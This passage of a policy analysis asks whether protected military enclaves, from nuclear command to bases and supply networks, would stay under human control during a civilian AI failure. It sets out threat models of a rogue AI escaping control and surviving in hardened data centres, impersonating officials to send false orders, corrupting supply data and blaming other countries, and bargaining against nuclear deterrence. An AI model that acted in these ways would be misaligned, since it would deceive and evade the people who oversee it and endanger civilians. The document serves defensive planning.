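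The Rideout strategy mainly addresses rival countries, and it could make a rogue AI harder to stop. Dispersed, well-protected data centres with backup power would help an AI industry survive an enemy attack. If the AI inside them escaped control, the same protections would help it survive a blackout, a network shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse. Gruetzemacher's physical shutdown controls would reduce this risk if builders installed them along with the shielding and generators. People would also need to be able to reach the controls, so a data centre's guards and locks should not depend on the AI it houses.

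## The cases compared: would forces stay under human control?

The table below compares the main systems. Some of the endurance figures are official, and others are estimates from published stocks. Much of the last column is inference, because governments say little about the software in these systems.

| System | Built to survive | Endurance | Civilian inputs it still needs | Who decides inside it | Where AI enters |
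|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne Mountain | Nuclear blast and electromagnetic pulse | Perhaps four weeks of generator fuel at full output; food unknown | Diesel, food, long-distance links | Officers who assess warnings and advise the president | Software that combines warning data |
| Missile launch centres | Blast, pulse, loss of the grid | No public figure | Diesel, mechanics, roads for relief crews | Two officers, on a valid order | The evidence behind the order |
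| Relay aircraft | Loss of command posts on the ground | 12 hours without refuelling (E-4B); about 72 with it (E-6B) | Runways, fuel, spare parts | A crew that checks and relays orders | Software from suppliers |
| Missile submarines on patrol | Search and attack | About 90 days of food | None until they return to port | The captain and second-in-command, on a valid order | The evidence behind the order |
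| Perimeter | Death or isolation of Russia's leaders | Unknown | Unknown | Duty officers, if the president has authorised them | None publicly known |
| Major US bases | Short power cuts | Target of 90 days; present figure unknown | Power, water, fuel, staff who live off base | The base commander | Software at utilities and suppliers |
| NATO's central European pipelines | Loss of commercial fuel deliveries | About 36 days at 2016 demand | Refineries, ports, probably power for pumps | National dispatchers | Refinery and scheduling software |
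| Government cargo ships | A shortage of commercial ships | Until crews need relief | Volunteer mariners, railways, ports | Civilian captains and officials | Cargo booking and tracking |
| Ammunition plants | Loss of commercial weapons makers | Set by the scarcest component | Gas, chemicals, parts | Mostly company managers | Software at suppliers |
| SIPRNet | Eavesdropping and intrusion | As long as leased lines and generators work | Commercial cables, software fixes | Military administrators | Attacks on its flaws; models running on it |
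| AI models on classified networks | Loss of contact with the supplier | Months without a new version; less without power | Electricity, new versions | The staff who use the answers | The system is AI |

Nuclear command has the best protection in the table. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for American lawmakers, cites an estimate of $154 billion to maintain and modernise it from 2025 to 2034. But the forces it directs can do little except threaten or carry out a nuclear strike. The troops who could guard a power station, clear a port or truck food into a city depend much more on civilian fuel, railways and networks.

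Nuclear and conventional forces do share some links. The hardened AEHF satellites serve both. The part of the nuclear network that must survive an attack also connects the president with the combatant commanders, as CSIS notes, and those commanders direct conventional forces too. So in a civilian breakdown, a president could probably still reach a four-star headquarters, but that headquarters might struggle to reach its own supply units.

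Anyone who expects protected enclaves to keep useful military power in human hands has to accept five premises:

1. The enclaves survive physically.
2. They outlast the failure.
3. They do not share its cause.
4. The people inside keep lawful authority and enough information.
5. What they can still do is of use.

### Surviving physically

Most failures of civilian AI would do no direct damage to military buildings. A fault at a power company, for example, would damage neither an ordinary barracks nor a launch centre built to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. Hardening therefore matters only if somebody uses weapons, as in Vermeer's last-resort plan to attack a rogue AI with electromagnetic pulses.

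Shields and blast doors decay, and most of the test results are not public. A hostile AI that controlled vehicles or drones could also block diesel deliveries on the road outside. But soldiers can guard a road, and the machines blocking it would need fuel and repairs themselves. Physical survival is probably the safest of the five premises, but it is also the least informative, since most unprotected units would survive too.

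### Outlasting the failure

Submarines are the best case here because they carry 90 days of food, though only a submarine that has just sailed has all of it left. If patrol start dates were evenly spaced, a third of the submarines at sea would run out of food within 30 days and two-thirds within 60.

Bases are less certain, because the Pentagon's 90 days is only a target and burnt-out transformers could take longer than that to replace.

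Commanders could make supplies last longer by closing some bases. Suppose ten bases each have ten days of fuel. If their commanders immediately shut eight and truck the fuel to the other two, those two can run for 50 days. The forces would do much less, and the plan needs drivers, open roads and someone with the authority to close eight bases. But a few essential functions could last longer than the figures for single sites suggest.

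### Avoiding the same fault

Missile crews turn switches by hand and check codes they keep locked up, so there is no obvious way for a flaw in a commercial AI model to stop them. Human crews also fail differently from software. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an essay by a former naval officer, points out that a soldier who turns traitor does local damage, while a compromised program can affect every unit that uses it at the same time.

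Missile warning has a similar safeguard. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warning system draws on two independent sources that use different physics, such as radar and infrared satellites. One broken sensor should therefore not be enough to report an attack. But software has to bring the two sources together, and a fault there could undo their independence:

P ≈ ab + f

Here a and b are the chances that each source wrongly shows an attack, and f is the chance that the software invents one. If a and b are each one in 1,000, both sources will be wrong about once in a million. If f is one in 10,000, the total chance of a false warning is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. These numbers are invented, but they show why an AI model that summarised both sources could be more dangerous than a bad radar.

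The Pentagon is also linking nuclear command more closely with conventional command and looking for commercial systems to use in it, which gives faults in civilian systems more ways to reach nuclear command. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the 2022 nuclear policy review did promise to keep a human involved in every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond launch alone. The promise would protect the warning system only if officers could still look at the radar and satellite data separately, and had practised doing so.

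This premise is strong for launch procedures but weak for logistics and intelligence analysis, where the armed forces buy the same models, chips and encryption as everyone else.

### Keeping lawful authority

Neither Congress nor military leaders can overrule a president's order to use nuclear weapons, as the Congressional Research Service explains. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, has said that officers must follow orders that are legal and come from "competent authority". If the president dies, that authority passes to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, then the president pro tempore of the Senate (usually the majority party's longest-serving senator), and then the cabinet.

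A failure of civilian networks raises a different problem, because all these people might be alive but some of them unreachable. The Twenty-Fifth Amendment to the Constitution covers a president who is unable to serve. A president can hand over power by sending a written declaration to the Speaker and the president pro tempore. If the president cannot send one, the vice president can take over with the agreement of a majority of the cabinet, whose members would also have to be found. The amendment does not define inability, so lawyers could disagree about whether it covers a healthy president who cannot communicate.

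If the vice president is missing too, the law gives even less guidance. The Continuity of Government Commission's *Preserving Our Institutions* (2009), by a private group that included many former officials, imagines an attack on the Capitol during a presidential speech. The agriculture secretary, who had stayed away as a precaution, hesitates for hours before taking the oath. Thirteen hours later, the injured Speaker takes over. The president then wakes up and returns to office, but collapses. An undersecretary of state takes over next, followed by a newly chosen president pro tempore. Five people hold presidential power within about a week, and at times it is unclear who holds it.

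The commission also considered a case much closer to a communications failure, in which the agriculture secretary becomes acting president and the secretary of state, who ranks higher, is later found to have been alive but out of contact. The commission found no clear answer as to which of them would then be president.

Congress has not changed the main rules of presidential succession since 1947. They allow a Speaker who was unavailable at first to displace a cabinet member who has become acting president. Ornstein and Marshall warn in *Our Perilous Succession Process* that a Speaker could use this power to threaten an acting president who refused the Speaker's demands. An acting president's orders to the armed forces might therefore remain in force for less than a day.

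The whole line of succession could plausibly be lost at once. Prosecutors have accused a man of trying to assassinate the president at the White House Correspondents' Dinner on 25 April 2026 (CBS News, *White House Correspondents' Dinner rescheduled for July 24 after shooting*, 2026). Ornstein and Marshall write that nearly everyone in the line of succession was in the ballroom. The one clear exception was Chuck Grassley, the 92-year-old president pro tempore. In September, on the 25th anniversary of the 2001 attacks, Ornstein argued in *25 Year Later, We Still Haven’t Dealt with the Continuity Gaps* (2026) that the country was still unprepared for such a catastrophe.

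In Senate testimony, Fortier (2003) warned that a nuclear bomb in Washington might produce "a parade of generals, undersecretaries, governors and others claiming to be in charge". Launch codes would not settle such a dispute, because they show only that an order came from somebody who held the codes, not that this person was lawfully president. Officers at a command post might have to choose between two claimants without being able to ask a court.

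Fortier wanted Congress to create several offices outside Washington and add them to the line of succession. This makes sense as protection against a bomb, but in a communications failure it helps that everyone in the line works in the same city. The vice president could send a car to the Speaker's house, and a cabinet majority could probably meet within a day. The worst legal confusion over succession comes from mass death, which a failure of civilian AI would not necessarily cause.

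Conventional forces also have more sources of authority than nuclear forces do. State governors command their own National Guard units unless the president has taken them into federal service. Pentagon policy lets local commanders answer a civil authority's request for help saving lives if they can't get approval in time. Governors might compete for the same fuel, but troops would not have to wait for the president before acting.

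### Keeping enough information

Some analysts estimate that a president who receives warning of a missile attack might have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. Leaders facing a blackout have no such deadline, so they could spend days finding out what had happened.

That extra time would help much less if a hostile AI kept supplying false information. It could imitate a governor's voice in a call to a Guard commander, or send a base a convincing message that the Speaker had become acting president. A launch order needs codes that such an AI would probably not have, but a request to move trucks usually has no comparable protection. Commanders could insist on call-backs, couriers and code words agreed in person. These precautions require few resources, but people have to agree on them before the crisis.

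Overall, the people inside would probably keep the authority to do nothing and to carry out local work. They would be much less certain to have the authority and knowledge for a large new operation, such as moving a division across the country or attacking a suspected enemy.

### Could nuclear threats deter an AI?

A nuclear force is useful mainly because its threats change what other people do. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubted that such threats would work on a powerful AI outside human control. Deterrence needs an adversary that perceives a threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. An AI that could copy itself and secure its own computing power might not respond that way. The three work at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, so they have no obvious reason to play down what nuclear weapons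 can do.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers in more detail what humans could threaten. Countries at war often spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. An AI may have no cities, territory or civilians to threaten. Its data centres may be in human cities, so attacking them could kill the people the attack was meant to protect.

His paper uses a standard model of bargaining, in which two sides compete for resources worth 1 in total and war destroys a fraction d of them. If the AI's chance of winning is p, the value of war to the AI is:

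W = p(1 − d)

If p is one half and d is 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to the AI, and it would reject any peaceful share smaller than that. If nuclear weapons raised d to 0.8, war would be worth only 0.1, and the AI should accept a much worse deal, which is how deterrence is supposed to work.

Goldstein uses the same d for both sides, but the losses could be very unequal. Suppose nuclear war destroyed 80 per cent of what humans valued but only 20 per cent of what the AI valued, because the AI had copies elsewhere. War would still be worth 0.4 to the AI but only 0.1 to the humans, so the nuclear threat would have weakened the humans' own position.

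An AI that still relied on human power stations, chip factories and repair crews would have much more to lose. A threat to destroy that infrastructure might deter it, if it believed that people would carry out the threat despite the harm to themselves. Cutting power to one data centre is a more believable threat and needs no nuclear weapons. As robots took over more of the repair work, even this leverage would shrink.

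Goldstein suggests ways to make bargaining easier. One is a published "price list", an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard. For each human city, the list might name a computing cluster that people would destroy if the AI destroyed the city. This would work only if the AI cared about the cluster and could not copy itself elsewhere. Goldstein also considers giving AI systems their own territory, or property and contract rights so that they could gain from trade. Either would give an AI more to lose from war, but governments could hardly arrange them during a crisis. His analysis assumes AI with roughly human-level power, and a vastly stronger system would have little reason to bargain.

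Nuclear forces could still deter other governments. If a foreign state wanted to exploit an American breakdown, submarines on patrol would give it a good reason not to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes another kind of deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project, for instance by cyberattack. Both kinds depend on knowing whom to blame. Generous and colleagues warn that AI could make attacks very hard to trace or spread disinformation about who was responsible, so a government might threaten the wrong country.

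They also propose work that protected sites could do without threatening anyone. Researchers could study rogue AI on an isolated machine, and the government could train special teams and store their equipment in advance. They want more secrecy too, because developers now train AI on public descriptions of how people plan to detect and stop malicious systems. An underground site with its own power would be a good place for such a team, and would probably help more against a rogue AI than another missile would.

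### What conventional forces could still do

Helping a nearby city takes much less than sending an armoured division overseas, which needs railways, ports and contractors. If 100 army trucks each made a 60-mile round trip every day at five miles per gallon, they would burn 1,200 gallons a day. With five tonnes in each truck, they could deliver a kilogram of food a day to each of half a million people.

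Finding 500 tonnes of food a day is harder. The food would have to come from warehouses and farms whose software and suppliers might have failed. The army can supply drivers and guards, but it cannot replace the food industry.

Simple manual controls would make more equipment usable. The Dakota Digital Academy essay describes a "Get-Home Box" that let sailors steer a ship with basic electrical signals if its advanced electronics failed. Its author wants similar backups to keep the water and lights on at bases. He also recalls serving on a ship whose defence system could fire by itself, and turning a key to cut its firing signal. Such controls are useful only if crews practise with them.

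The premise about usefulness is weakest for the systems that best meet the other premises. A missile submarine might meet all of those and still be unable to help a hospital, while a National Guard unit with working trucks could help a great deal for a few weeks.

### A two-week outage

If the AI systems running much of a country's power and freight stopped by accident for two weeks, the missile submarines would be barely affected. Cheyenne Mountain and the launch centres would run on generators, and the relay aircraft could mostly stay on the ground because other communication routes to the submarines would still work.

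Ordinary bases would do worse. Some generators would fail in the second week, and commanders would have to cancel training and perhaps flights, as American commanders did at Incirlik. Staff would miss shifts to look after their families. But officers could still give orders, and soldiers could obey or question them. Officials would probably locate the president and the cabinet within a day.

Forces would almost certainly stay under human control through an outage like this. The main danger is that the outage might coincide with a confrontation between nuclear powers, when one side could mistake a silent command post for the start of an attack.

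### A hostile AI on public networks

A hostile AI would probably attack information and supply long before it reached a weapon. It could corrupt freight bookings and blame another country. Doubt about the attacker's identity divided the players in Smith and colleagues' exercise.

SIPRNet and the nuclear networks might stay uncompromised for some time, so senior commanders could still talk. But they would base their decisions on reports that began on civilian systems. A commander with working communications who believed a false report would be in a worse position than one who was cut off, because the first could send orders based on it.

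Forces could fall back on paper orders and couriers. A team driving in shifts at 50 miles an hour could carry an order 1,000 miles in 20 hours. That is fast enough to send troops to a power station, though far too slow to defend against drones.

In this case, humans would probably keep more control over some forces than others. Nuclear weapons would stay under human control unless false warnings deceived a president. Many conventional units would stay under their own officers' control, but the national leadership might lose the ability to direct them as a single force. The biggest uncertainty is whether an intruder could use the AI already running inside military networks.

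### Decades of growing dependence

Stored fuel would not protect against a failure that takes thirty years. In this case the power stays on and the forces keep obeying orders, while AI systems increasingly influence what the forces buy, whom they hire and what their leaders believe.

Humans could lose control of military forces through the budget process. Kulveit and colleagues describe corporate lobbying, but officials might also use AI to write the studies that justify automated weapons. A legislature that no longer had the staff to check such a study would vote for the weapons lawfully. Officers inside a bunker would then be following valid orders from a government that no longer understood its own choices.

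Recruits bring the skills of the society they grew up in. If 10 per cent of an organisation's staff leave each year and none of their replacements has learned to work without AI, the share who still can after t years is:

s = 0.9^t

It falls to about 35 per cent after ten years and 12 per cent after twenty. Training can reverse this while there are still people able to teach. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars and resumed about 15 years later. Nobody knows whether an army could relearn as easily how to supply a division without software.

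Suppliers could lock in dependence for much longer. The first of the Navy's new Columbia-class missile submarines is due in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. If engineers leave out a manual control now because software does the job better, later crews may have no practical way to add it.

War could speed all this up. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, studied smaller wars, including civil wars and proxy wars. They suggest that time pressure may lead armies to deploy AI before it is safe, and that governments worn down by a long conflict may use it to replace officials they have lost. Early choices could then be hard to undo. They call this the most speculative part of their work, and note that the effect could be small or even reverse if AI helped people decide without replacing them.

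The enclaves fail here because their money, crews and parts all come from the society that has become dependent on AI. An isolated site could preserve manuals, tools and a few trained people, which would be worth doing, but it could not keep a whole army independent of the economy that supports it.

### What "first" could mean

The claim that civilian failure comes first can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

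The claim may mean only that people would lose control of civilian AI before military AI. This is plausible because companies seem to give AI more freedom in everyday work than militaries do, and the unclassified systems that move freight are easier to attack than SIPRNet, a classified military network. A military cyber weapon that escaped its makers would be a counterexample, and a fault shared by civilian and military models could make both fail on the same day. Bunkers and fuel tanks affect what happens after a civilian failure, so they do not bear on whether civilian AI would fail first.

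A much stronger reading is that a civilian failure alone would end human control of military forces. One force that stayed under lawful orders throughout such a failure would disprove this as a general rule. Missile submarines and many ordinary army units would probably do so in an outage of several weeks. The reading is far more plausible for slow dependence, in which the government giving the orders has itself lost control.

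The claim may also mean that the civilian failure would do the most harm. People could die from lack of water, medicine and food even if every soldier still obeyed orders and the missile force worked perfectly.

| Premise | Civilian failure comes earlier | It is enough to end military control | It does the most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclaves survive physically | No bearing | Counts against it | Little bearing |
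| They outlast the failure | No bearing | Counts against it | Gives troops more time to help |
| They do not share its cause | If false, both may fail together | If false, both may fail without one causing the other | If false, military failures add to the harm |
| They keep authority and information | No bearing | Counts against it | Makes a disastrous order less likely |
| They can do something useful | No bearing | Little bearing, since an idle force can still be under control | Limits the harm to civilians |

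Nuclear weapons complicate the comparison between civilian and military harm. A 1 per cent chance of a war that kills 100 million people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of one million. If a civilian breakdown killed fewer than one million people but raised the chance of such a war by one percentage point, most of its expected harm would come from the added risk of war.
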